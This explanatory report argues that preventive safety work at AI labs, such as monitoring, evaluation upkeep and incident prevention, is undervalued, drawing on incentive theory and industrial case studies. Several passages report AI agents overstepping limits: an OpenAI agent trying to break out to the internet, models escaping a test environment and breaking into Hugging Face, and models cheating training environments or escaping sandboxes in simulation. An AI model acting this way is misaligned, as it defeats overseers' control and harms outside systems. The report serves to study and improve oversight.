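# Why preventive safety work is undervalued inside AI labs and how to fix the incentives

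## What preventive safety work is at an AI developer

Preventive safety work at an AI developer aims to stop incidents before they occur or spread. AI developers, or labs, are companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI that train frontier AI models, the most advanced general-purpose systems of the day. Most preventive work is routine engineering. It competes for people and computing time with production work, which yields a visible output now, such as a trained model, a feature or a release.

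In a hypothetical week of preventive safety work, an engineer discovers on Monday that every model has failed one programming test since March because a file the test needs has moved, and she repairs the test. She spends Tuesday and Wednesday extending monitoring software that colleagues wrote for the company's coding assistants to a type of training run it has never covered. On Thursday she stages a harmless violation to check whether the alert reaches the person on call. It goes to someone who changed teams in the spring, so she corrects the rota and tries again. On Friday she completes a follow-up task from last year's incident by deleting a password that several systems still share. By the end of the week, she has not improved any model or given customers anything new, and her manager would need time to understand what she did.

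The engineer is imaginary, but Anthropic and OpenAI both described tasks like hers in 2026, after incidents of their own. Even the missing file can matter. In May 2026, OpenAI gave an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) a spreadsheet task whose source files it could not access. The agent kept looking for a workaround and tried to break through an internal software service to reach the internet. OpenAI describes this in its technical report on the July 2026 incident, in which its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

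### Monitoring, evaluation upkeep and incident prevention

Monitoring is automated or human review of what models do, with a process for acting on alerts. Some of it covers customers' use of models. At Anthropic, a Safeguards Team designs and implements the detection used to enforce the company's usage policy (Anthropic Transparency Hub, 2026). The rest covers the models that a developer's own staff use. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system in which a second model reads the commands and reasoning in each coding session after it ends and sends suspicious cases to human reviewers. Since July, OpenAI has extended this kind of review to training and evaluation runs. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within half an hour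 that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Monitoring is working well when a staged attack reaches a human reviewer in time to matter and someone knows what the system covers. A week without alerts is not enough, because the monitor may be missing traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. From May 2025 to April 2026, reviewers would have seen the same queue whether contractors were behaving well or badly. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report has separate headings for running the monitors, testing them and responding to incidents, which suggests how much work is needed beyond the monitor itself.

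An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Evaluation upkeep means repairing, replacing and revalidating these tests so that their results stay meaningful. The people who built a task usually have to fix it, alongside a quality team if the developer has one, and outside testers do the same for the evaluations they run. Upkeep has succeeded when a low score means that the model could not do the task and a high score means that it did the task honestly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers who run cybersecurity evaluations to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, and to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox (an isolated computing environment) has no unintended connection to the internet.

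Training environments, where a model learns by trial and reward, need the same care because they also consist of a task, a sandbox and a grader. In April 2026 Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the review process and flagged over 10% of the environments because the task was broken, the environment was misconfigured, or a model could collect the reward without doing the work. The company returned flagged environments to training only after they were fixed.

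Incident prevention means repairing weaknesses before a person or a model exploits them, and following up on past incidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). Security and infrastructure engineers do most of it. In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers cut the number of accounts with standing access to customer data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also set computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and retired old configurations. A good result in this work means closing a way in and having some evidence that a colleague has tried to use it. OpenAI is adding automated probers for this testing, which are programs that regularly check whether its controls still work.

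### Upkeep and published research

Developers also do safety research that ends in a paper or a blog post. This research may prevent a great deal in the long run, but this report does not count it as preventive work. Unlike correcting a rota, it produces a finding that other people can cite and that its named authors can take to their next job.

Anthropic's account of its spring and summer includes an example of each. Besides the freeze, it describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where models could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Anthropic gave the experiment its own post on its Alignment Science blog. The 80 environments came from upkeep. Monitoring had caught a model cheating in some, and quality reviewers had found the others. Without those reviewers, the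 researchers would have had to find or build defective environments themselves.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that most AI safety research tries to improve a component, through a better model or another benchmark, and treats safety as a problem that someone can solve. They contrast this with the "continual effort and activity, management and repair" that safety has required in aviation, nuclear power and other industries. They also write that organisations seldom value maintenance properly or count it in their models of risk. Their evidence comes mostly from past disasters and includes no measurements from inside AI developers, so their claim about maintenance is a well-grounded hypothesis when applied to those companies.

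### Production, protection and the "dynamic non-event"

James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, divided an organisation's work into production, which makes whatever the organisation exists to make, and protection, which uses measures such as alarms, inspections and training to keep production from hurting anyone. Both draw on the same staff. According to O'Neill's summary of Reason's 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organisational Accidents*, protection erodes during long stretches without a serious accident because something more pressing always turns up. The margin of safety also shrinks when production grows and protection does not.

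In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its vetting tools and human reviewers could check them, even though it had added to those tools with each generation of models.

Reason's distinction between production and protection needs care when used to explain accidents. Goh, Love and colleagues (2012) observe in *Organizational Accidents* that people often cite production pressure as an underlying cause, but that the relation between production and protection is complex and existing theories had not dealt with it adequately. The two also overlap in practice. Repairing a training environment makes a model safer and probably more useful, so the person who does it may find a sponsor on the production side. Production staff have no similar reason to sponsor the deletion of the password. If that guess is right, incident prevention should be the most undervalued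 of the three kinds of preventive work.

Protection that works is also hard to describe. In *The Human Contribution*, Reason compares safety to health, in that people know far more about the momentary absences of either than about its lasting presence. They can count injuries and close calls but struggle to explain what being safe consists of.

The organisational theorist Karl Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event". It is a non-event because nothing happens, and dynamic because people must keep adjusting to produce that outcome, since each change in one part of a system calls for a compensating change in another. An air traffic controller who ends every shift without a collision has given different instructions each time, because the traffic and the weather differed. When an AI developer puts a new, more persistent model in a sandbox built for the previous one, someone has to tighten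 the sandbox to get the same result. In his 1987 article *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability*, Weick drew on air traffic control and NASA and urged organisations to praise reliability, which suggests that he did not expect them to do so unprompted.

However, a reliable system can still be unsafe. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) criticise the two main schools of thought on organisational safety for, among other faults, confusing reliability with safety. One of those schools grew partly from Weick's work. Kroll and colleagues also point out that accidents can happen when every component does what its designers specified. For example, an alert that always arrives within a minute is reliable, but it does nothing for a training run if it covers only coding assistants.

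### Process capability, a stock that wears away

Over time, chores like the engineer's add to what management research calls process capability, which is how much good output an organisation gets from an hour of work. For preventive work, that output might be the training environments a reviewer vets correctly or the alerts a responder resolves in a shift.

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, treat process capability as a stock, like the water in a bath. Time spent on improvement slowly fills it, and it drains as machines wear and procedures go out of date. Output is hours worked multiplied by process capability, so a 20% longer working week may yield 20% more while the overtime lasts, whereas a better process raises the yield of every later hour. Improving something fairly simple, such as the yield of machines in a workshop,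 takes a few months, but improving something as complex as product development can take several years. The gains also fade sooner in organisations where products and people change quickly.

Repenning and Sterman drew their cases from industries such as cars, semiconductors and chemicals. AI developers change their products far faster than chemical plants do, so if Repenning and Sterman's model applies to AI developers at all, the gains from past preventive work should erode faster there.

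Process capability can fall behind while model capability, which is what an AI model can do, advances quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's security team concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because its new model, Mythos, was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. Better models can also help with defence, and Anthropic uses its own to probe its sandboxes for weaknesses. Each developer would have to measure whether that help keeps pace with its exposure.

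### The claim, and what could show it

Preventive safety work is undervalued if it gets less money, time and credit than its value warrants. Showing this requires evidence of both what the work receives and what it is worth, and its worth depends on incidents that did not happen.

At Anthropic, at least, money may be the smallest shortage. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports from the company's investor prospectus that it still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. He also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more, so there is serious competition for the computing power a monitor needs.

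The best evidence would come from a developer's own records. Those records could show whether people who maintain monitors are promoted as often as people who ship features, and what share of staff and computing power goes to upkeep. A list of known weaknesses, with the dates each was reported and fixed, would be better evidence than statements about priorities. But developers publish little about promotions, staffing or safety budgets.

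AI developers do publish some evidence against the claim that they undervalue preventive work. In the spring of 2026, before its July incidents came to light, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new features, and let teams return only when they had met strict exit criteria. Its public log of safety goals also records unglamorous work, such as an internal report, finished by April 2026, on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. A sceptic could take the redeployment as a sign that normal staffing had fallen well short. It was also temporary, and Anthropic says it missed evaluations, where the July incidents occurred. Still, pausing most new features for this work shows that Anthropic valued prevention to some degree.

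AI developers have published little data on their monitoring. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, names Anthropic and OpenAI as the only companies known to have published anything about reviewing their internal agents' activity after the fact. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks reach a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor catches everything its employees had flagged, which means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI recommends that companies report the share of model outputs they monitor. Anthropic also reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but that figure doesn't show what went undetected.

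Much of the case therefore has to rest on incident reports and on evidence from other industries. Incident reports are valuable because they date warnings and repairs, but companies write them about their own failures and tend to leave the organisational part until last. OpenAI confined its Hugging Face report to technical lessons and is still reviewing how its staff respond to such incidents. After Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, the office of US Representative Casar sent a follow-up letter listing questions the company had not fully answered, including whether anyone inside or outside it had warned of the risk. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, lists a *New York Times* article whose headline alleges that OpenAI ignored employees who warned about its security. Such evidence can establish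 that a particular warning went unheeded, but not how often this happens, because warnings that someone acted on seldom make the news.

Unlike AI developers, other industries have decades of records, and researchers have been able to interview their staff. But their machines and products mostly change more slowly, and their accidents are easier to recognise. A finding from a car plant is therefore stronger evidence about AI developers when a developer's own disclosures show the same sequence of events than when only the vocabulary is similar.

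## Why a failure that never happened earns little credit

Suppose a team at an AI developer cuts its serious incidents from an average of four a year to two. If the team's manager wants to be reasonably sure the improvement is real before promoting anyone for it, she will need about four and a half years of records.

If incidents occur independently and at a steady average rate, they follow a Poisson process, and when they are rare, the yearly count varies widely relative to its average. A team that averages four a year will often have two or six. The manager therefore has to decide how often she is willing to be wrong. By a common convention, she accepts a 5% risk of crediting a team that has changed nothing (a one-sided 5% test) and asks for an 80% chance of recognising a team that has halved its incidents (80% power).

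The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about one half, almost regardless of the average, and this gives a short formula. With an old rate of λ₀ incidents a year and a new rate of λ₁, the number of years she needs is

T = (1.645 + 0.842)² / [4(√λ₀ − √λ₁)²]

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that match the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The top line comes to 6.18. For a fall from four to two, the bottom line is 4 × (2 − 1.414)², or 1.37, so T is 4.5 years. In that time the old rate would produce about 18 incidents and the new rate about nine, and the manager can credit the team if she counts 11 or fewer.

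Going from one incident every two years to one every four also halves the incident rate, but the denominator shrinks to 0.17 and T grows to 36 years, more than three times as long as OpenAI has existed.

Both figures are optimistic because they assume the manager knows the old rate exactly. If she has to estimate it from records, the first case takes nine years of data before the change and nine after. An AI developer will replace its models many times in that period, so the underlying rate is unlikely to stay constant.

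Companies usually review staff every six or twelve months. In a single year, a team that still averages four incidents has a 24% chance of having two or fewer, which would look at least as good as the improved team's average of two. A manager can learn even less from one year when incidents are rarer. The chance of a year without incidents is 61% if they average one every two years and 78% if they average one every four. If the manager initially saw a 50% chance that the team had halved its rate from the first of these to the second, a year without incidents should raise her confidence only to 56%. Even if she is patient, fair and good at statistics, she can have very little evidence to judge the team by unless she has measures that don't depend on accidents happening.

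### Paying for what can be measured

A manager who knows all this still has to decide what to reward. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer (the principal) who cannot see how hard a worker (the agent) tries. The employer sees only a measure of the work, x = t + ε, where t is effort and ε is random noise with variance σ². The worker's pay is a fixed sum plus α times x, so α is how much pay depends on measured performance.

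The simplest version has one task, and each unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer. Effort costs the worker ct²/2, where a larger c means that extra effort becomes burdensome sooner. The worker also dislikes unpredictable pay, and bearing that risk costs rα²σ²/2, where r is the strength of the dislike. The worker stops when one more unit of effort would cost as much as it earns, which happens when ct = α, or t = α/c. Since the employer has to compensate the worker for both costs, the best α maximises the value of the work minus the effort and the risk:

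α/c − α²/(2c) − rα²σ²/2

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/c − α/c − rασ² = 0, and therefore

α = 1/(1 + rcσ²)

The weight is 1 for a perfect measure and falls towards zero as the noise grows. The two halvings show how fast. One unit of effort here is the work that halves incidents, and each team's yearly count is rescaled so that this work changes it by one. At the new incident rates, σ² is 0.5 for the team that goes from four incidents a year to two, and 4 for the team that goes from one every two years to one every four. If rc equals 1, the best weights are 0.67 and 0.2.

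A low weight on prevention does little harm when prevention is someone's whole job. It does more harm when the same person also does production work, which is easier to measure. Suppose rcσ² for shipping features is 0.25, so the best weight for that task alone is 0.8. An engineer who earns 0.8 per unit of effort on features and 0.2 on monitoring, and finds both equally tiring, will spend the whole week on features. To get any monitoring, the employer has to pay the same rate for both. The engineer's pay then depends on the noise in both measures, and the best common weight falls to 1/(1 + rc(σ₁² + σ₂²)), or 0.19. If nobody can measure prevention at all, the best weight on both tasks is zero, which means a flat salary.

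The first remedy is to weaken the bonus on the task that is easy to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat wage can be best even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, provided the unmeasured task is essential. They also show that the best employment contract pays a fixed wage in a case close to upkeep, where an employee both produces output and looks after an asset whose changing value nobody can measure. In fast-food chains, franchisees, who own the long-run value of their outlets, keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of near-identical company-owned outlets typically receive no explicit incentives. This is consistent with the theory, though other theories could explain it.

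A flat salary works in the model only because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like working up to a point and will divide their time as the employer asks. This is probably truer of people who chose safety jobs than of most employees. But removing cash bonuses may change little if promotion still depends on measured output such as shipping.

The other remedy is to separate the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should group easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, even when the two workers are identical, and give stronger incentives to the first. A dedicated monitoring team is one way to do this. The model leaves out a social problem, which is that ambitious people will notice that the production job brings larger rewards. Some prevention work is also hard to separate, because the person who builds a training environment is often the one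 best placed to repair it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom think their model best suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. Employers need a longer horizon for large, rare losses, and *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2010) provides one. In its model, an agent's effort lowers the chance of such losses, but the employer sees only the losses. Under the best contract, the employer withholds pay until a long enough stretch has passed without a loss, suspends payment when one occurs, and shrinks the operation after repeated losses.

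Suppose an employee saves effort worth $50,000 a year by skipping preventive work. If the work would prevent two incidents a year, a penalty of $25,000 per incident makes it worth doing. If it would prevent only one every four years, the penalty has to be $200,000. Few employees could pay that, so the employer must first build up deferred pay that the employee could lose after an incident.

An employer can therefore reward a clean record in principle, despite the 36 years, because it can make carelessness not worth the risk without establishing who was careful. But the contract also punishes careful people who are unlucky, and it works only if everyone can see a loss when it happens. At an AI developer, the first sign of an incident may be a line in a log that the penalised team maintains, and a $200,000 penalty would give that team a strong reason not to look.

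### Voters, levees and missing recipients

These models describe calculating employers, but American elections provide some evidence of how people judge prevention in practice. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending in US counties with the vote for the president's party in the five elections from 1988 to 2004, controlling for each county's lasting characteristics and for national swings. An increase in post-disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote.

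Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on disaster preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on disaster relief. The $15 figure is an average over past projects and depends on assumed rates of interest and depreciation. The next project would probably return less, but the return would have to be far lower to justify spending so much more on relief than on preparedness.

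Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when they began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president to thank is probably not the cause. The results changed little when only spending in the year before the election was counted, which is evidence against short memory as the explanation. Larger projects did no better with voters than small ones. Voters did reward relief that went directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as debris removal. Almost no preparedness money went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward preparedness spending that did.

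A farmer who receives a cheque after a flood knows who helped him, but people protected by a levee don't know that they would have been flooded without it. Likewise, when an engineer deletes a shared password, the customers whose data an intruder would have stolen don't know that she protected them.

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters seem interested only in disaster relief, not prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) dispute this in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted government to put prevention before relief and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to fund either prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Respondents did not have to pay these hypothetical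 taxes, and the sample was not random. But real voters also approved 9 of the 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that Gilens and colleagues found (82%), compared with 75% of comparable referendums in general.

The two sets of results are compatible because survey respondents learned what the governor had spent, whereas most voters never hear about the levee. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study that traced opposition to missing or mistaken information about the benefits of preparedness, not to a lack of experience with disasters. Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief.

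The comparison is loose, because managers at an AI developer know more than voters and are paid to judge such things. But if it holds, many managers would value prevention when someone showed it to them, and some may be underestimating how much their own superiors would reward it.

### Luck that looks like skill

Even a near miss, which makes a danger visible, may not earn prevention more credit. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss in which only chance prevented failure. They rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed. A manager who had spent money to remove the danger would thus have earned about as much credit as one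 who had left it in place and been lucky.

In further studies, people who knew of a near miss chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily come to think failure was less likely.

How cautious people are after a near miss depends partly on how it is described. Suppose a model under test tries to reach the internet and a firewall blocks it. One engineer may report that the defences held, while another may report that the model tried to get out and that the firewall was there only because someone had forgotten to remove it. *Interpreting Near Misses*, from the industrial hygiene association AIHA, summarises later work by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin on these two kinds of account. Reassuring accounts substantially reduce the precautions people take. Alarming accounts leave people only about as cautious as those who never heard of a near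 miss.

Leaders can apparently help an organisation keep better track of its near misses. According to ScienceBlog, Peter Madsen found that NASA catalogued near misses better when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. The space shuttle *Columbia*, lost in 2003 after foam struck it during launch, flew when reporting was low. Foam had hit shuttles on at least seven earlier launches.

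### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how a whole organisation can come to interpret danger this way. Her 1996 book on the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* introduced the term "normalization of deviance" for what happens when people repeatedly depart from a safety norm, suffer no disaster, and come to regard the departure as normal. NASA's engineers had openly documented erosion of the O-rings, the seals in the booster rockets, but each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable.

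By the night before *Challenger* launched in January 1986, the burden of proof had shifted to engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer. They had to show that launching in freezing weather was unsafe, and they could not persuade the officials who made the decision. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. Vaughan thought that managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, because the organisation had kept giving them reasons to think so. She did not think they had coldly traded lives against the schedule.

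In such an organisation, prevention does worse than go unrewarded. Every success weakens the standing of whoever asked for the precaution.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers face the same conditions. Competition turns an evaluation that might delay a release into an obstacle. When a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, both the model and the tests seem vindicated. What safety staff learn may never reach the people who decide on releases. Developers also largely write, run and enforce their own safety rules, much as Boeing employees did certification work on the 737 MAX that the US aviation regulator nominally oversaw.

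Past success is evidence of safety, so Barkett and colleagues go too far in calling the inference from one to the other "logically invalid". But the evidence is far weaker than it feels. The shuttle programme flew 24 missions safely before *Challenger* was lost on the 25th. If every flight carried the same risk, those 24 safe returns would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a chance of disaster of up to about 12% per flight. The evidence is weaker still for AI developers, because the next model will differ from the last by more than one shuttle flight differed from another.

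Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters because they are well documented, so they have no comparison with organisations that worked under similar pressure and avoided disaster. The larger weakness is their evidence about AI developers. It includes the departures of safety researchers and revisions to safety policies, which, as they acknowledge, would also fit organisations that were learning. They also point out that AI developers talk about these risks far more than NASA or Boeing did, and that an engineer can inspect an O-ring more easily than a model's tendency to misbehave.

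An investigator looking for normalization in Vaughan's sense would need evidence of a written norm, a departure that staff knew about, and a series of decisions to accept it. Few of the incidents that developers have disclosed include that evidence. The bioweapon filters for Anthropic's contractors were off, which was an ordinary oversight unless the company's staff knew about the gap and judged it acceptable. Anthropic's freeze on its training environments suggests the opposite of normalization, because the company stopped to repair defects that it could have come to accept.

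OpenAI's case is harder to classify. Its agent tried to reach the internet in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. If staff saw the May attempt and carried on because it had done no harm, they were doing what Vaughan described. OpenAI limited its report to technical lessons, so outsiders cannot tell whether that happened.

Barkett and colleagues suggest a test that outsiders could run. Developers' safety policies should change when new safety information arrives if they are learning, and loosen after competitive events if they are normalizing. The paper leaves this test to future work. Until someone runs it, the paper is more useful as a guide to what investigators should ask than as a diagnosis.

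### When doubt about prevention is reasonable

A manager who withholds credit for preventive work may be right to do so. Years can pass without a failure even when the prevention was useless, and the people who run a preventive programme have every reason to claim credit for those years.

The best-known dispute of this kind is about the year-2000 computer repairs. Many older programs stored the year as two digits and would have confused 2000 with 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that the repairs cost about $100 billion in the United States alone. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A special US Senate committee that had followed the repairs called the outcome a crisis averted. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the comprehensive repair work had been unnecessary, and that organisations could have fixed many systems when they failed.

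Sceptics pointed to countries such as Italy and South Korea, and to many schools and small businesses, which had done much less and also had few problems. Defenders replied that these places depended less on computers and benefited from repairs that software suppliers had made for everyone. Some faults did get through. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong Down's syndrome screening results.

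Probably some of the spending was essential and some was wasted. We can't tell how much of each from the quiet New Year, and the comparison with Italy is weak evidence at best.

Programmers could get better evidence before the deadline by copying a payroll system, setting its clock forward to 2000 and watching it fail, then repairing it and running it again. A log of such tests shows what a repair was worth before any disaster happens. A sceptical manager can fairly ask for such a log, but not for a visible fall in rare incidents, which even excellent work could not produce within her career.

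AI developers can sometimes run the same kind of test. Anthropic's experiment with 80 defective training environments showed how badly a model can turn out if nobody removes such defects. It did not measure how often an unrepaired environment would have led to real harm, but it gives the reviewers who find these defects a better claim to credit than a year without incidents could.

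## The capability trap: how skipped upkeep pays at first and costs later

Even a manager who values preventive work may cut it when a deadline slips, because for a while output goes up and nothing breaks. Repenning and Sterman drew on more than a dozen case studies to model how this goes wrong, and they call the result the capability trap. Under pressure for output, people skip upkeep. Process capability then declines, output falls short again, and managers respond with more pressure.

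### Four feedback loops

The model starts from the gap between the output managers want and the output they get. Repenning and Sterman rarely found a process that exceeded expectations. Most organisations were reluctant to hire staff or buy equipment, which left managers with two ways to close the gap.

One way to close a performance gap is to make people work harder, through overtime, tougher targets or more frequent reviews. People work longer hours and produce more, so the gap shrinks and the pressure eases. This is a balancing loop, a chain of effects that pushes a quantity back towards a target. At one company, senior vice-presidents reviewed the performance of individual machines on the factory floor, and staff understood that they had to keep the machines busy no matter what.

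The other is to work smarter, which means giving people time to find the causes of defects, test solutions and train. This loop is also balancing, since a better process closes the gap, but improvement takes months or years and some experiments fail. When a production line stops and an important customer is waiting, a sensible manager gets the line running and orders overtime. She should then give back the time she took from improvement, but in most of the organisations that Repenning and Sterman studied, managers never did.

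Working harder and working smarter compete for the same hours. Once people have given up their breaks and evenings, they can meet a higher target only by taking time from upkeep. This creates the reinvestment loop, which reinforces both gains and losses in process capability. When capability rises, the gap between performance and the target shrinks and people have more time for upkeep, which raises capability further. The same loop makes a decline worse, because people who are further behind the target have less time for upkeep.

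The shortcuts loop explains why the decline is so easy to start. Time taken from upkeep can go to production immediately. A supervisor who skips scheduled maintenance keeps the machine running and saves the cost of the maintenance, and the machine probably won't break that afternoon. Repenning and Sterman call the interval before the damage appears a "grace period". A software engineer who skips documentation to finish on time also has a grace period, which ends weeks or months later when she comes back to fix bugs and has to work out what she did.

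### A toy evaluation team

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a team at an AI developer spends a share s of its time on evaluation upkeep and the rest on running evaluations. Its output is

Output = (1 − s)C

where C is process capability. C moves towards s/0.3 with a time constant of six months, which means that it covers about 63% of the remaining distance every six months:

dC/dt = (s/0.3 − C)/6

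with time in months. If the team spends 30% of its time on upkeep, C settles at 1 and output at 0.70.

A release is approaching, and the manager cuts upkeep to 10%. Output jumps to 0.90 the same day, because the team has more time and its tools are still in good order. Then C begins to slide towards one third:

C(t) = 1/3 + (2/3)e^(−t/6)

After about 2.4 months, output is back at 0.70. It ends at 0.30.

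If the manager sees only quarterly averages, she will probably think the cut was a good decision, because output averages 0.77 in the first quarter, a gain of 10%. It then falls to 0.59 and 0.47 in the next two quarters. A little over five months after the cut, the team's total output since then drops below what it would have produced without the cut.

Suppose she realises her mistake once output has settled at 0.30, and restores upkeep to 30%. Output immediately falls to about 0.23, because the team now has less time to run evaluations and C is still one third. Output takes four weeks to return to 0.30 and more than 11 months to come within 10% of the original 0.70. If her boss reviews the decision after two weeks, it will look like a failure.

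In this example, even the original team was doing too little upkeep. Long-run output is (1 − s)s/0.3, which peaks at 0.83 when s is 0.5. But raising upkeep from 30% to 50% would first lower output from 0.70 to 0.50, and output would stay below its starting level for five and a half months. Because of this temporary loss, even a team that isn't in trouble can find more upkeep hard to justify.

### How managers learn the wrong lesson

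A manager whose team falls short has to decide whether the process or the people are to blame. People tend to look for causes close in time and place to the effect. When a machine operator turns out defective parts, the manager can see the operator but has long forgotten the maintenance skipped in the spring. Psychologists use the term "fundamental attribution error" for the habit of blaming a person's character for the effects of a situation.

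Repenning and Sterman argue that experience then strengthens the mistake. In their example, a manager needs six more hours of productive work from each person every week. She thinks her staff are slacking and presses them to do more. They gain two hours by giving up breaks and web-surfing, and take the other four from training and process improvement. She sees the extra output and concludes that all six hours had been lost to slacking, when only two had. Because she has overestimated the effect of pressure threefold, she will press harder next time.

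Repenning and Sterman call this a self-confirming attribution error. Staff make it worse by hiding their shortcuts, since few people want to tell a boss that they can't meet all their targets. Engineers at one firm called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each concealed known defects, hoping that someone else's would be found first. When a manager eventually discovers the shortcuts, they look like proof that her staff need closer supervision.

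The factor of three is an illustration, not a measurement. The evidence for the error itself comes from 64 interviews with 56 people at a US carmaker's electronics division, reported in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002). The same executive had led two improvement programmes there. One cut the time needed to make a product from about 15 days to less than one. The other was supposed to increase product development output by 50% in two years, but it missed most of its objectives.

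Managers blamed the failure on undisciplined engineers. Most of the engineers thought the new process was good but said they had never had time to learn its tools, because they still had all their old work to do. Several managers in the successful programme said that progress had depended on no longer looking for someone to blame.

The interviews took place after both programmes had ended, and knowing which one had worked may have affected what people said. The programmes also differed in how quickly they showed results. Factory staff could see production times fall within the first year, whereas a new product took years to develop. That delay could explain much of the difference in outcomes even if no manager had blamed anyone. Repenning and Sterman include the delay in their explanation, but two programmes are too few to separate its effect from that of blame.

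### DuPont and the Lima refinery

By 1991, the chemical company DuPont was spending 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, but its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. It had more maintenance staff for its size than any competitor in the comparison, yet its mechanics worked more overtime. It held too many spare parts and still paid extra for rush deliveries of critical ones.

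Repenning and Sterman trace this kind of decline to cost-cutting that began with the 1973 oil crisis. Maintenance managers couldn't refuse to repair broken equipment, so they cut planned maintenance and training. Breakdowns increased, and mechanics had to leave planned work to deal with them. Operators who were already behind on production then became less willing to stop a working machine for servicing.

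Winston Ledet, an experienced DuPont manager, worked with a team to build a simulation of the problem and turned it into a role-playing exercise called the Manufacturing Game. Players ran a plant with frequent breakdowns. Those who kept cutting planned maintenance saved money for a while before their costs climbed, while those who invested in it did worse at first, before their costs fell. This took a few hours in the game and would take months in a real plant. About 1,200 people had taken part in the workshop by the end of 1992.

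DuPont measured progress by how long pumps ran between failures. At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, this time rose by an average of 12% with each doubling of cumulative operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%. At 23 comparable plants outside the programme, the time between failures rose by 5% with each doubling, and costs rose by 7%. After three doublings at those rates, pumps would run about 40% longer between failures at the participating plants and 16% longer at the others.

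BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, had declined similarly after cost-cutting in the 1980s. In 1994 an equipment specialist, a maintenance training supervisor and an engineer introduced Ledet's workshop there, without orders from senior management. Maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, but managers who had played the game expected this and kept going.

The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58. Annual pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their earlier level. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and how to solve it for eight years. BP had announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery because it could not find a buyer at an acceptable price, but in 1998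 another company agreed to buy it for $215 million and keep it open.

DuPont's evidence is stronger than Lima's because it includes other plants for comparison. But nobody assigned plants to the programme at random, so the ones that adopted it may have had better managers or more slack to begin with. Lima has no comparison group, and its count of pump failures starts three years before the programme did, so some of the fall may have come before the programme began. The threat of closure could also have helped reduce failures, since some employees left and those who stayed had a strong reason to make the refinery worth saving.

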